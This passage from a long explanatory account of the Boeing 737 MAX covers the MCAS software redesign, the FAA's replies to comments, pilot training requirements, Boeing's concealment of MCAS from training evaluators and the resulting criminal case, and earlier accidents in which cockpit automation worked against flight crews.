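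MCAS can still run on one sensor, but only if the aircraft detects an electrical fault in the other. The aircraft then marks the faulty sensor's data as invalid, and MCAS uses the remaining sensor until landing. The FAA considered it extremely improbable that the remaining sensor would then fail undetected on the same flight. FAA pilots tested that combination of failures anyway and found that they could control the single MCAS command that resulted.

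A false signal that swings up and down is harder to catch because it could cross the MCAS threshold repeatedly, and each crossing might look like a new event. Boeing added a filter called middle-value select to deal with this. One commenter worried that the filter could become unstable. The FAA replied that it had tested both an oscillating signal and a steady error of up to 5.5 degrees, and found the design safe.

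MCAS now activates only if the angle of attack (AOA) rises past a threshold after the flaps are up and while a pilot is flying by hand. It can then trim nose-down by at most 2.5 degrees in total, and less at high speed. The pilot can pause it by pressing a thumb switch. When the pilot releases the switch, MCAS can continue only if the AOA is still high and increasing, and only up to what remains of the original limit. It cannot activate again until the AOA drops well below the threshold.

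If the allowance is 2.5 degrees and the pilot interrupts MCAS after 1 degree, MCAS can add no more than 1.5 degrees, however often the pilot trims afterward. Under the old rule, a stabilizer that started in trim at 5.5 units could reach the nose-down stop in four rounds if the pilot undid only 1.5 degrees of each 2.5-degree command. The new rule allows only one round, which leaves the stabilizer at 4.5 units, 1 degree out of trim.

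Boeing also changed how MCAS undoes its own trim. When the angle of attack falls, MCAS now removes only the nose-down trim it has added since the pilot last used the thumb switches, so the stabilizer returns to the setting the pilot chose.

An aircraft could experience several high-AOA events in one flight, and the allowance resets each time. The software therefore disables both MCAS and ordinary speed trim once the stabilizer passes a reference position. Up to that point, a pilot can control pitch with the column alone.

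On the original MAX, neither flight control computer checked the other's trim commands, so a fault in a single integrated circuit could, in theory, cause the kind of trim runaway that the FAA reportedly simulated after the crashes. The redesign added a monitor that detects and stops a false trim command from either computer, whether or not it comes from MCAS.

Comparing two computers catches a fault in one of them, but it wouldn't catch a mistake in a program that both run. The FAA relied on testing and on the software's development standard to guard against such mistakes, and it certified the software at Level A, the most demanding level.

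The same review found trim wires that ran too close together to meet the separation rules. A short circuit there could have caused runaway trim even without MCAS. The FAA estimated that installing the new flight-control software would take one hour and cost $85 per aircraft, while separating the wires would take up to 79 hours and cost up to $10,505.

### The Lion Air fault under the new logic

The left angle-of-attack vane on the Lion Air aircraft read about 21 degrees too high from the start of the takeoff roll, nearly four times the new limit for disagreement between the two vanes. With the redesigned software, the flight computers would have detected the disagreement and disabled MCAS for the rest of the flight.

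The new activation rule would probably have kept MCAS from activating even without the comparison. The false reading was already above the threshold when the flaps came up, and it stayed above, so it would never have risen through the threshold as MCAS now requires.

If both protections had failed on Flight 610, the redesigned MCAS could have made only one command, moving the stabilizer 2.5 degrees nose-down. The original MCAS moved it about 5.7 degrees nose-down in four commands while the first officer was flying. With the redesign, his short corrections would have reduced the mistrim without starting another command.

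The crew would still have had a difficult few minutes. The captain's stick shaker would have activated at liftoff, and the two pilots' displays would have shown different speeds and altitudes. The crew would also have seen SPEED TRIM FAIL, an alert that requires no action, and AOA DISAGREE, an alert that now works on every MAX. But the aircraft would have stayed in trim while the pilots worked through the Airspeed Unreliable checklist.

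With the redesign and the new dispatch rule, Flight 610 should not have left Jakarta with the fault. The SPEED TRIM FAIL light would have come on during the previous night's flight, giving the engineer a reason to check the AOA sensors even though the captain's log entry left so much out. Airlines may no longer dispatch a MAX with the Speed Trim System out of order. The sensor's manufacturer also added a final, independent test to its repair manual to catch the kind of calibration error that investigators suspected in Florida.

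The AOA DISAGREE alert has a wider tolerance than the MCAS monitor, because airflow differs more between the two sides of the nose at low speed. A 7-degree difference between the sensors would disable MCAS without triggering the alert, which needs a difference of 10 degrees. Some commenters thought this would confuse crews, but the FAA kept both limits.

### The controls that Boeing did not restore

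Two commenters wanted column cutout to work as it had on earlier 737s. The FAA replied that this would prevent MCAS from working. Boeing added a second, software version of the cutout, which stops a computer from commanding trim against the column. MCAS commands still bypass both versions.

Letting MCAS bypass the column cutout is much less dangerous now that its commands can't keep repeating, but the cutout was a valuable safeguard. When the FAA was asked whether earlier 737s needed a similar fix, because a single computer also runs their speed trim, it said that their full-time column cutout "effectively" protected them. During an MCAS command, the MAX relies on software monitoring instead.

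Many commenters asked for the NG's separate cutout switches, which would let a crew stop automatic trim and keep using the thumb switches. The FAA said crews no longer need that option for an MCAS failure, because the software detects the failure and stops MCAS, so pilots can leave the cutout switches alone and keep using the thumb switches. That reasoning is sound for the failures the monitors catch. In any other runaway, a crew that uses the cutout switches can still trim only with the wheel. For that case, the FAA cited its tests of wheel forces and the new limit on mistrim.

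Others proposed a dedicated, guarded MCAS switch, a light to show when MCAS was off, and a spoken warning. The FAA considered these unnecessary because MCAS now turns itself off after a detected fault, existing lights indicate this, and the cutout switches remain as a backup.

In all three replies, the FAA considered whether Boeing's design met the rules and removed the unsafe condition. It said it assesses the designs manufacturers propose and does not prescribe them. It was not trying to determine whether a separate switch would have made the aircraft even safer.

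It turned down several other requests in the same rule:

| Request | The FAA's reply |
|---|---|
| Tell pilots whenever MCAS is moving the stabilizer | The trim wheel already turns, and another alert could distract a crew close to a stall |
| Add a procedure for extending the flaps to stop MCAS | Extending them at high speed could damage them, and MCAS failures no longer need a quick response |
| Detect a failed vane from other evidence, such as a heater failure together with a sudden jump in AOA | The rules do not require it |
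| Let pilots silence a false overspeed warning | This has nothing to do with the unsafe condition |
| Make the changed cockpit alerts meet current alerting rules | The MAX meets the rules that apply to it, and the NG's very similar system has a good record |

The first reply is weak because the turning trim wheel had been easy to miss on the Lion Air flights. That weakness matters less now that MCAS should act only when the angle of attack really is high. The last three requests came up again within a few years.

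### Removing the deadline for the crew

The FAA's draft rule included a sentence about the "timeliness" of pilots' responses. Boeing asked the agency to change it, pointing out that every emergency procedure calls for a reasonably prompt response, but the FAA kept its wording.

On the original MAX, it wrote, a crew facing a false MCAS command had to use secondary controls within a relatively short time to keep control of the aircraft. They could use the thumb switches, but they had to make "large continuous commands versus several short duration commands". Otherwise they had to use the cutout switches or grab the trim wheel. With the new software, pilots can keep control with the column alone after any foreseeable failure, and they don't have to rush to use the other controls.

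The redesign changed the software, whereas in November 2018 the FAA had left it alone and given pilots more instructions. The override controls are the same ones the Ethiopian crew had, but they now have much less to counteract, and pulling back on the control column is enough to keep the aircraft flying.

The evidence for the new design comes from better tests than the original had. In 2012, Boeing simulated the stabilizer's movement without the alerts that a faulty angle-of-attack vane causes. Evaluations of the redesign reproduced those alerts together, during takeoff and other demanding phases of flight. Airline pilots of varying experience took part, and human factors specialists observed. Much of the evidence still came from Boeing. The FAA reports about 50 hours of its own flight and simulator tests, and says it analysed more than 4,000 hours of Boeing's testing. The NTSB, which had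 criticised the original assumptions about pilots, told the FAA that the proposal showed "positive progress".

The assurance covers foreseeable failures, and Boeing had believed it understood the failures of the original MCAS too. But a wrong assumption about how pilots respond would do less harm now, because the mistrim no longer builds up when they respond slowly or only partly.

### The runaway stabilizer checklist of 2020

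The FAA's rule added or changed eight emergency procedures. The new Runaway Stabilizer checklist applies when the stabilizer moves without a command, either continuously or "in a manner not appropriate for flight conditions". The second condition covers short bursts of trim like those on the Lion Air flights.

The new checklist also adds a step that the 2018 directive had mentioned only in a note. Pilots use the thumb switches for electric trim to reduce the force on the column before they move the cutout switches. If the stabilizer keeps moving after the cutout, they grasp the trim wheel and hold it. They must not re-engage the autopilot or autothrottle. According to the checklist, turning the wheel may take both pilots and gets easier at lower speed. The advice on trimming first and on speed would have been useful to the Ethiopian crew.

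Some pilots and airlines thought there was too much to remember. Airlines for America, a trade group, and the Southwest Airlines Pilots Association suggested merging some of the memorised steps. The FAA found that pilots would still have to perform the same number of actions, and would be more likely to forget one if several shared a line.

BALPA and Ethiopian Airlines wanted a single checklist for unreliable airspeed and a runaway stabilizer, since one faulty angle-of-attack vane had caused both. The FAA declined because a checklist has to work for every failure that might lead a crew to it. It had also watched several crews deal with the two problems together and concluded that, with the redesigned MCAS, it no longer mattered much which checklist they ran first.

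### The argument over the stick shaker

The redesign did not prevent false stick shaker activations. Pilots' unions, Ethiopian Airlines and the aviation regulator of the United Arab Emirates asked for a procedure to silence the shaker by pulling its circuit breaker, a safety switch that cuts power to the shaker's motor. One commenter objected that this would also let crews silence a real stall warning.

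The FAA agreed that the stick shaker's noise was distracting but refused to add checklist steps for silencing it by pulling circuit breakers. It argued that the new software had removed the main cause of the excessive workload and that a stick shaker doesn't make the aircraft harder to control. It also objected that not every pilot could easily reach the breakers from a normal seated position, that the steps would lengthen an already long checklist, and that someone might pull the wrong breaker.

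The European and Canadian regulators, EASA and Transport Canada, came to the opposite conclusion. When they cleared the MAX in January 2021, both allowed crews to disable a stick shaker that had gone off falsely. EASA also temporarily barred the use of the autopilot for certain high-precision landings. According to Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026), Transport Canada also required the company to add a switch for disabling the stick shaker, because it held that the constant noise and vibration affected pilots' ability to keep flying safely.

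The Lion Air evidence supports the European and Canadian regulators' view that pilots should be able to silence a false stick shaker, since even the crew that landed safely had trouble communicating over the noise. The FAA's practical objections have some merit, but they concern circuit breakers, and a switch within easy reach would resolve most of them.

Accounts differ on what EASA required for the AOA system. Aviation Week's *Boeing Jump-Starts 737 MAX Angle-Of-Attack System Retrofits* reports that the agency required a better system as part of agreeing to the aircraft's return. Boeing's *Changes to the 737 MAX / Additional Updates* says an unnamed regulator requested one but did not make it a condition for flying again. Both could be true if EASA let the MAX return on the understanding that Boeing would improve the system later.

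### A third source of AOA data

The improvement is called enhanced angle of attack. Although people often describe it as a third AOA source, the aircraft still has two vanes. Five software monitors compare each vane's behaviour with what it should be doing at that point in the flight. Boeing describes three of the checks:

- As the aircraft lifts off, a working vane should swing briefly to a high value.
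- Once the aircraft has gained speed, the reading should settle near zero.
- A vane that jumps to a very high value while its heater loses current has probably hit something, such as a bird.

If an angle-of-attack vane fails a check, the system blocks its data or substitutes a default value before the error can spread to the airspeed, altitude and stall warning. The pilots see the message AOA FAIL, which, unlike AOA DISAGREE, shows whether the left or right vane is faulty.

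The third check closely matches the sensor failure on Flight 302. It is also nearly the same as what Turkey's regulator and Ethiopian Airlines suggested to the FAA in 2020. The Lion Air vane had a steady error, so it should have failed the second check soon after takeoff.

Boeing's engineers searched several million 737 flight records and concluded that the monitors would have caught every AOA failure in them. This is strong evidence that the monitors can catch the kinds of failure that have already happened. If they miss one, a pilot can pull a new switch to stop the stick shaker.

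The system took much longer to reach airlines than Boeing had planned. In 2021 the journalist Guy Norris reported that it had passed its critical design review and that Boeing would flight-test it in 2022 on the MAX 10, the longest version of the aircraft. At the time, Boeing expected the MAX 10 to be certified in 2023.

### The exemption from Congress and the retrofit deadlines

Congress linked the enhanced system to a dispute about cockpit alerts. The certification act of December 2020 barred the FAA, after two years, from approving any new airliner model without a modern crew alerting system. The MAX 7 and MAX 10 lacked one and were going to miss the deadline. In December 2022 Congress exempted them and in return required safety improvements on every MAX. Aviation Week's *New Federal Law Mandates Safety System Upgrades For 737 MAX* adds that Boeing must pay for the upgrades.

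The MAX therefore kept a warning system that leaves pilots to work out which of several alerts matters most. The enhanced AOA system reduces this problem when a vane is faulty, because it prevents most of the false alerts, but it won't help a crew whose alerts come from another fault.

The FAA certified the MAX 7, the smallest model, on 3 August 2026 (ABC News, *FAA certifies Boeing's new 737 Max 7 jetliner for flight*, 2026). Its certification programme had begun in 2018 (Ryan, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 7*, 2026). The MAX 10 followed on 20 October after nearly 1,000 test flights. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, calls it the first commercial aircraft certified under the full requirements of the 2020 act, although the exemption still applied to its alerting system.

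FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) sets out two deadlines for the rest of the fleet, triggered by approval of the MAX 10. From October 2027, the agency may issue a first airworthiness certificate to a MAX only if its design includes the enhanced AOA system and a means of shutting off stall and overspeed warnings, or their equivalents. From October 2029, no MAX may fly without them.

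The law thus requires a way to detect a failed vane from other evidence and a way to silence a false overspeed warning, both of which the FAA had turned down in 2020. It also gives American crews a way to stop a false stick shaker. Boeing had begun installing the wiring in new aircraft before the MAX 10 was approved, but airlines may keep flying older aircraft without the system until the 2029 deadline.

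## Simulator training and practice with the trim wheel

Boeing designed the original MAX so that 737 NG pilots could qualify on it with a few hours of lessons on a computer or tablet, without practising in a MAX simulator. The lessons did not mention MCAS. Since November 2020, the FAA has required pilots to use the trim wheel in a simulator before they fly a MAX, and to repeat the exercise at least every three years.

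### Why Boeing wanted Level B

When a manufacturer brings out a new version of an airliner, the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group decides what "differences training" pilots of the older version need. It compares the two aircraft item by item and gives each difference a level from A to E. The FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Report* (2020) on the 737 defines the levels roughly as follows:

| Level | How pilots learn | When it applies |
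|---|---|---|
| A | Reading a bulletin or manual revision | Forgetting the information would not affect safety |
| B | A class, video or computer lesson | The systems work similarly, but pilots must understand the difference |
| C | Interactive software or a trainer for one system | Pilots must practise individual procedures |
| D | A flight training device or basic simulator | Pilots must combine several skills in real time |
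| E | An advanced full flight simulator or the aircraft itself | The difference is significant and usually affects handling |

The highest level given to any one difference sets the minimum for the whole aircraft. Boeing could therefore have lost its Level B rating for the MAX because of a single system that needed simulator practice.

According to a Department of Justice (2021) statement of facts that Boeing accepted as true, a pilot could complete Level B training anywhere in a matter of hours. Level D training generally meant travelling to a simulator that cost millions of dollars, and the airline lost revenue from flights the pilot would otherwise have flown. Keeping the MAX at Level B made it more attractive to airlines that already flew the NG, and was one of Boeing's stated objectives in designing the aircraft. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per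 aircraft if the FAA required simulator training, according to the House transportation committee.

Boeing's technical pilots, who gave the evaluation group information, felt this pressure. In December 2014 one of them wrote that if the MAX lost Level B, colleagues would blame him for costing Boeing "tens of millions of dollars".

### How MCAS disappeared from the manuals

In June 2015 Boeing told the FAA evaluation group that decided on pilot training that MCAS could act only in a high-speed "wind-up turn", a tightening spiral that test pilots fly for certification but airline pilots should never need. Boeing later extended MCAS's speed range from about Mach 0.6–0.8 to about Mach 0.2–0.8, which covered nearly all of the aircraft's flying. It told the FAA staff who judged the aircraft's airworthiness about the change, but not the evaluation group.

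On 16 August 2016 the evaluation group provisionally set the training at Level B, partly because it still believed the earlier description of MCAS. Boeing's chief technical pilot understood that the decision assumed no significant changes to the aircraft's systems. Like the group, he apparently did not yet know that MCAS had been extended.

He found out on 15 November, when MCAS activated at low speed while he was flying a simulator. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that it wasn't a lie, because nobody had told them. A senior engineer then confirmed that MCAS could act outside high-speed turns.

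Neither technical pilot corrected the evaluation group's understanding. A week after the simulator flight, the chief technical pilot proposed deleting a reference to MCAS from the group's draft report, saying that MCAS operated outside the normal range of flight. He repeated the request in January 2017, and the group agreed. Its July 2017 report required Level B training and did not mention MCAS. Because the report determined some of what manufacturers had to include in manuals and training for US airlines, MCAS was missing from those too.

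The Department of Justice attributes the deception to these two employees, who it says acted at least partly to benefit Boeing. But the wish to play down MCAS was older and more widespread. Minutes of the 2013 meeting, obtained by the House committee, show employees already worrying that a "new function" would mean more training. In 2017, Boeing employees also discouraged Lion Air from giving its MAX pilots simulator training, according to messages Boeing later gave to Congress.

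### The criminal case, 2021 to 2026

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. The charge concerned what the two technical pilots had concealed from the training evaluators, not the design of MCAS. The same day, prosecutors agreed to defer the case if Boeing paid about $2.5 billion, including $500 million for the victims' families, and improved its compliance programme.

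Prosecutors separately charged the former chief technical pilot with wire fraud. His lawyers called him a scapegoat. A jury acquitted him in March 2022, though Boeing's own admission still stood.

The case against Boeing then failed to reach a trial, as the timeline in the Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company* shows. In May 2024 the department found that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by not running an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing agreed that July to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea agreement in December. In May 2025 the department signed a non-prosecution agreement instead and asked him to dismiss the charge. The agreement required Boeing to pay or invest about $1.1 billion.

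O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025. According to Fortune (2025), the department had argued that a jury might acquit Boeing and spare it any further punishment. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog where a lawyer for some of the families wrote about the case, reports that the judge thought the agreement was not consistent with the public interest. But he concluded that he had no legal basis to block it.

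Boeing's lawyer told an appeals court that more than 60 families supported the agreement and dozens more did not oppose it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Other families asked the court to set the agreement aside, but the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) rejected their petitions on 31 March. The judges found that prosecutors had consulted the families as the law required, and that the victims' rights law gave the court no power to review whether the dismissal was in the public interest.

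The same court refused a rehearing in May, and its decision took effect on 18 June 2026. In *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*, Ryan (2026) described the criminal case as over by September, when a second fund of $444.5 million was about to start paying the victims' estates. Divided equally among 346 people, that is about $1.28 million each. The charge remained dismissed, but the government can bring it back if Boeing breaks the 2025 agreement.

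No court tried whether better training would have prevented the crashes. O'Connor came closest in October 2022, when he ruled that the conspiracy had "directly and proximately" harmed the families who brought the claim. The appeals court went further in its background summary, which said that pilots' unfamiliarity with the changes to MCAS had caused the crashes. The accident investigators found a much wider set of causes, including the design and its dependence on one sensor.

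Honest disclosure would probably have helped the Lion Air crew most, because the captain could have learned from a manual that described MCAS what kept moving his stabilizer. The Ethiopian crew already had the bulletin and directive issued after the first crash, so they needed practice more than information. A higher level of differences training might have given them that practice, but only if it had included a runaway stabilizer and a realistically heavy trim wheel. The FAA's decision also applied directly only to US airlines, though other regulators might have followed it.

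### A simulator wheel that was too easy to turn

Practice in a MAX simulator could also have misled crews about how hard the trim wheel is to turn. In May 2019 *The New York Times* reported that Boeing had discovered a software flaw that kept the simulators from reproducing the very large force a pilot would need to turn the wheel at high speed after MCAS had moved the stabilizer.

A simulator has no tail in an airflow, so it has to generate the trim wheel's resistance artificially. If the resistance is too low, a crew can move the cutout switches early, wind the stabilizer back by hand and conclude that the order of the steps hardly matters, when on Flight 302 it was very important. An airline that had chosen to rehearse a runaway stabilizer in a MAX simulator before the crashes could therefore have made its pilots too confident in the wheel.

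Boeing said it had corrected the software and given simulator operators additional information. By July 2019 the simulator that Ethiopian investigators used in Addis Ababa could make the trim wheel immovable, which suggests that this simulator, at least, could produce heavy loads. How accurate those loads were is less clear, because the investigators did not report comparing them with a real aircraft's.

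### Gatwick and the change of mind about simulators

Even after the second crash, the FAA did not at first think that pilots needed simulator training. AVweb's *FAA Posts Updated MAX Training Requirements* describes a 2019 draft that added only ground lessons on MCAS. The evaluators had tested revised software in March 2019 and found that the MAX still handled enough like the NG to support their original decision.

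That comparison tested normal handling, not whether pilots could recognise a runaway stabiliser or turn a trim wheel that was hard to move. Boeing maintained until January 2020 that computer lessons were enough, then recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots.

In September 2020, regulators from the United States, the European Union, Canada and Brazil jointly evaluated the new checklists and Boeing's proposed training at London's Gatwick Airport. According to the FAA, the crews included airline pilots from all four places, with varied levels of experience. Including them tested the training better than using only test pilots would have, because test pilots know the aircraft unusually well.

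The regulators concluded that pilots needed both ground training and time in a full flight simulator. They also identified three possible improvements to the Airspeed Unreliable checklist. The FAA published the draft training requirements on 6 October, took comments until 2 November and issued the final version two weeks later.

### The five exercises

Every captain and first officer must complete the training before flying a MAX with the new software, including pilots who flew it before the grounding. The ground lessons cover MCAS, the revised checklists and warning lights, manual trim, and how to find a reliable airspeed. The simulator training consists of five exercises:

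| Exercise | Who must fly it | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS activates near or in a stall with the flaps up, then trims back during recovery | Each pilot | MAX |
| The stabilizer runs away, and the pilot uses each of Boeing's techniques for trimming by hand | Each pilot | MAX or NG |
| The pilot trims by hand during an approach, a go-around and a level-off | Each pilot | MAX or NG |
| The monitor that compares the two flight control computers detects a fault, and the flight continues to a landing | Either pilot | MAX |
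| A false high AOA reading during takeoff makes the airspeed unreliable, and the crew later flies a go-around | Either pilot | MAX |

Only the second and third exercises use the trim wheel. They must also teach how airspeed and the load on the stabilizer affect the force needed to turn the wheel in each direction. In the runaway exercise, instructors must stress reducing the column force with the thumb switches before using the cutout switches. This corrects the habit that the Ethiopian investigators criticised.

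Pilots must repeat the trim, runaway-stabilizer and unreliable-airspeed training at least once every 36 months. They do not have to repeat the MCAS demonstration, although MCAS remains part of the recurring ground lessons. This priority is sensible because a pilot is more likely to need the general skills than to fly close enough to a stall for the new MCAS to activate.

The FAA extended part of the programme to pilots who fly only the NG. In a notice on the new training, the agency explains that the MAX and the NG have similar warning, air-data and stabilizer trim systems. This similarity is also a good reason to allow NG simulators for the wheel exercises.

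The requirements do not specify a speed or amount of mistrim for the runaway exercise, so an airline could presumably meet them with an exercise in which the wheel is fairly easy to turn. Only one pilot in each crew has to fly the takeoff with the false AOA reading, and the other may practice only monitoring and reading checklists. The FAA's table of differences describes the change to the cutout switches as one of "panel nomenclature", as it did before the crashes.

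### What the pilots' unions objected to

BALPA, the British pilots' union, objected to a procedure that might need both pilots to turn the trim wheel. It argued that in an emergency one pilot should fly while the other works through the checklist. ALPA, its North American counterpart, shared this concern, and the Flight 302 crew's difficulty supports it.

Simulator practice can teach two pilots to coordinate on the trim wheel, but they still have no third person to help. The redesign's limit on how far MCAS can move the stabilizer is a better answer to the unions' objection, though the objection still has some merit when something other than MCAS causes the runaway.

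The FAA also rejected the Southwest pilots' union's request to merge some of the memorised steps in the runaway checklist. Its reasons don't show that pilots will remember all the steps years after training. The Gatwick evaluation doesn't show this either, because it was arranged for crews to use the checklists.

### How much a pilot keeps for three years

Research on other skills gives some idea of which skills fade without practice. In *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, Winfred Arthur and colleagues (1998) combined 53 earlier studies. The average loss was 0.1 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's scores vary) within a day of training and 1.4 after more than a year without practice. Physical skills faded less than skills that depended on memory and judgement.

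Stephen Casner and colleagues found a similar pattern among airline pilots in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). They had 16 pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' hand control and instrument scanning were still fairly good, even among those who seldom practised. The pilots had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures.

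Neither study tested a 737 trim wheel. If the same pattern applies, pilots will probably forget when to use the wheel and what to do first sooner than they forget how to crank it. Both Lion Air crews and the Ethiopian crew struggled mainly with recognition, timing and the amount of trim, so the part of the skill that fades faster may matter more.

Surprise also makes emergencies harder to handle. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner and colleagues gave 18 airline pilots familiar emergencies, first as training usually presents them and then unexpectedly. The pilots handled the familiar versions well but responded more slowly and much less consistently to the unexpected ones. A pilot who knows that a simulator session will include a runaway stabilizer is therefore practising the easier version.

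The FAA's report does not explain why it chose 36 months. The most direct way to test that interval would be to give crews an unannounced runaway shortly before their next session was due and record whether they trimmed before using the cutout switches. A draft revision of the FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Report*, written after February 2025, keeps the same interval. Unlike the 2020 version, it also advises airlines to list manual flying manoeuvres and assess the knowledge and skills each one requires.

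## Four earlier flights on which automation worked against the crew

Like the Lion Air pilots, a Scandinavian Airlines crew in 1991 faced an automatic function that nobody had told them about. On three later flights, all in Airbus aircraft, the pilots knew the automation in general but not how it would behave in their situation. This section covers these four flights because they resemble the MAX accidents in some ways, so they can't show how common such conflicts are.

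### Scandinavian Airlines 751, 1991

Flight 751 left Stockholm on 27 December 1991 with 129 people on board and clear ice on its wings. At liftoff the ice broke off and entered the two rear-mounted engines, damaging their fans. Twenty-five seconds after the captain began to raise the nose, the right engine started to surge. In a surge, the compressor cannot hold back the pressure inside the engine, and air bursts out of the front with a bang. Pilots can normally stop a surge by reducing power enough, but adding power makes it worse.

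The aircraft, an MD-81, had a function that added power. *Air Traffic Accident on 27 December 1991 at Gottrora, AB county* (1993), by the Swedish Board of Accident Investigation, traces this function to airlines' practice of cutting power soon after takeoff to reduce noise. If one engine failed after such a cut, the function raised the thrust of the other. It detected a failure when the engines' pressure ratios differed by at least 0.25 and their fan speeds by at least 7 percent. The first surge produced differences of 0.286 and 19.4 percent, so the function activated the autothrottle. The autothrottle always moves both throttles together, so the damaged engine got more power too. The FAA had not foreseen this when it approved the design.

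The captain pulled the right throttle back by about 10 percent of its travel. The automation had already pushed it forward by 7 percent, so he ended up only 3 percent below the original setting, and the throttle began to advance again as soon as he let go. The left engine started surging as well. Both engines failed within two seconds of each other, 78 seconds into the takeoff. The pilots glided the plane into a field. The fuselage broke into three pieces, but everyone survived.

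The crew had two effective ways to override the autothrottle. A pilot could always overpower the throttles by hand, but, as with the thumb switches on the MAX, this worked only while the pilot held on. A switch on either throttle would have disconnected the autothrottle for good. Nobody pressed it, because nobody in the cockpit knew the autothrottle was doing anything. The function had no warning light of its own, and the only signs were a changed label, a different lit button and the slow movement of the throttles.

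Nobody else at the airline knew about the function either. Scandinavian Airlines did not use the noise procedure, and the manufacturer's manuals described the function under headings about noise abatement and takeoff mode. The Board thought a careful reader of the manuals should have found it.

Thomas Haueter of the NTSB put more of the responsibility on the pilots and the airline, in comments that the Swedish Board of Accident Investigation printed with its report. He pointed out that the first officer had recognised a compressor stall and that reducing power was the well-known response. The captain did reduce power, but the automation cancelled most of the reduction. In a simulator trial, reaching the first action on the checklist took about as long as the engines had lasted. The Board could not establish whether the full 10 percent reduction would have stopped the surging, and it named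 the ice as the main cause.

After the crash, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual to warn that a surge could trigger the function. The first step in the new instructions was to disconnect the autothrottle. The Board also recommended a way to deactivate the function at airlines that had no use for it. It further recommended that regulators limit the certification of new versions of old aircraft without a fresh approval, which applies to the MAX as well. The MD-81's certificate was an extension of one that the FAA had issued for the DC-9 in 1965.

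### China Airlines 140, 1994

On the evening of 26 April 1994, the first officer of an Airbus A300 was hand-flying an approach to Nagoya when he accidentally triggered the go-around lever, which selects the mode for abandoning a landing. The lever sits just below the throttle knobs and moves in the same direction a pilot's hand does when reducing power. Thrust increased, and the aircraft levelled off above its proper path.

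The pilots still wanted to land. According to *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996), by Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, one of them then engaged both autopilots, perhaps hoping that they would bring the aircraft back to the approach path. But go-around mode was still active, so the autopilots commanded a climb. The first officer pushed the column, which moved the elevators nose-down, and the autopilots moved the stabilizer nose-up to compensate. The stabilizer and elevators together have about three times the area of the elevators alone, so the trim gradually overcame the effect of his push.

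| Seconds after the go-around lever | Event | Stabilizer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The first officer triggers the lever | 5.3 degrees nose-up |
| 13 | One of the pilots engages both autopilots | 5.3 degrees |
| 32 | The stabilizer reaches its limit | 12.3 degrees |
| 44 | The first officer switches the autopilots off | 12.3 degrees |
| 52 | An automatic stall protection increases thrust | 12.3 degrees |
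| 58 | The captain takes over and pushes the column fully forward | 12.3 degrees |
| 81 | The nose reaches 52.6 degrees above the horizon | Moving back towards 7.4 degrees |
| 100 | The aircraft hits the ground | – |

The crash killed 264 of the 271 people on board.

Pushing the column did not disconnect the autopilot because the aircraft was too low. In a letter to the FAA four months after the crash, the NTSB (1994) explained that above 1,500 feet a force of about 33 pounds on the column switched the autopilot off. Below that height, in the landing and go-around modes, the same force left the autopilot on and caused it to trim in the opposite direction to the push. The trim switches on the control wheel had no effect while the autopilot was engaged, and the cockpit recorder picked up what were probably three attempts to use them.

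The autopilots did switch off, but the stabilizer stayed at its limit. Two seconds later the first officer told the captain, "Sir, I still cannot push it down." The trim switches now worked again, and holding one nose-down would have begun to correct the mistrim, but the captain used them only in short bursts. The Commission believed he never realised where the stabilizer was.

The stall protection then responded to the rising angle of attack by adding thrust, which on this aircraft also pushes the nose up. With the stabilizer already at its nose-up limit, the extra thrust helped to cause a stall.

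The pilots had few cues that the stabilizer was moving, because the trim wheels turned almost silently in a dark cockpit. Airbus had originally designed a warning sound for stabilizer movement in both manual and automatic flight. When the British regulator asked it to reduce excessive warnings during automatic landings, Airbus removed the sound from all autopilot flight.

The crew's mistakes mattered a great deal. The captain twice told the first officer that go-around mode was still on but did not check that it had been cancelled, and he took control late. The manual warned against overriding the autopilot, but the Commission found the text confusing because it described the override as a protection against a faulty autopilot while prohibiting its use with a working one. The captain may have relied on his experience of the Boeing 747 and believed that a firm push would override the autopilot.

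In three earlier serious incidents, in 1985, 1989 and 1991, the autopilot had trimmed the aircraft against the pilots' control inputs. In the last of these, near Moscow, an A310 pitched up steeply three times and almost stalled before its crew regained control. In June 1993 Airbus offered a software change that would disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode if a pilot applied 33 pounds of force to the control column above 400 feet. Airbus classed the change as "Recommended", so China Airlines decided to install it whenever a flight control computer next needed repair. None needed repair before the crash. The Commission concluded that the change would have prevented the dangerous mistrim.

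The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission records that China Airlines finished modifying its fleet within five months of the accident. The French, American and Japanese regulators made the change compulsory. The Commission and the NTSB both wanted pilots to be able to disconnect the autopilot with the control column at any altitude. The Commission also advised France's regulator to review the design of the automation, because people think less well under stress and there is "a limit to how thoroughly a crew can be taught" to handle such situations.

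The NTSB presented American aircraft as the better model. It listed the ways Boeing and Douglas designs let a pilot override the automation, including column cutout, which Boeing later bypassed for MCAS.

### Qantas 72, 2008

The Airbus A330 is a fly-by-wire aircraft, meaning the pilots' controls send electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. The computers also apply limits, called protections, that the pilots cannot exceed. One protection lowers the nose if the angle of attack gets too close to a stall, whether the autopilot is on or off.

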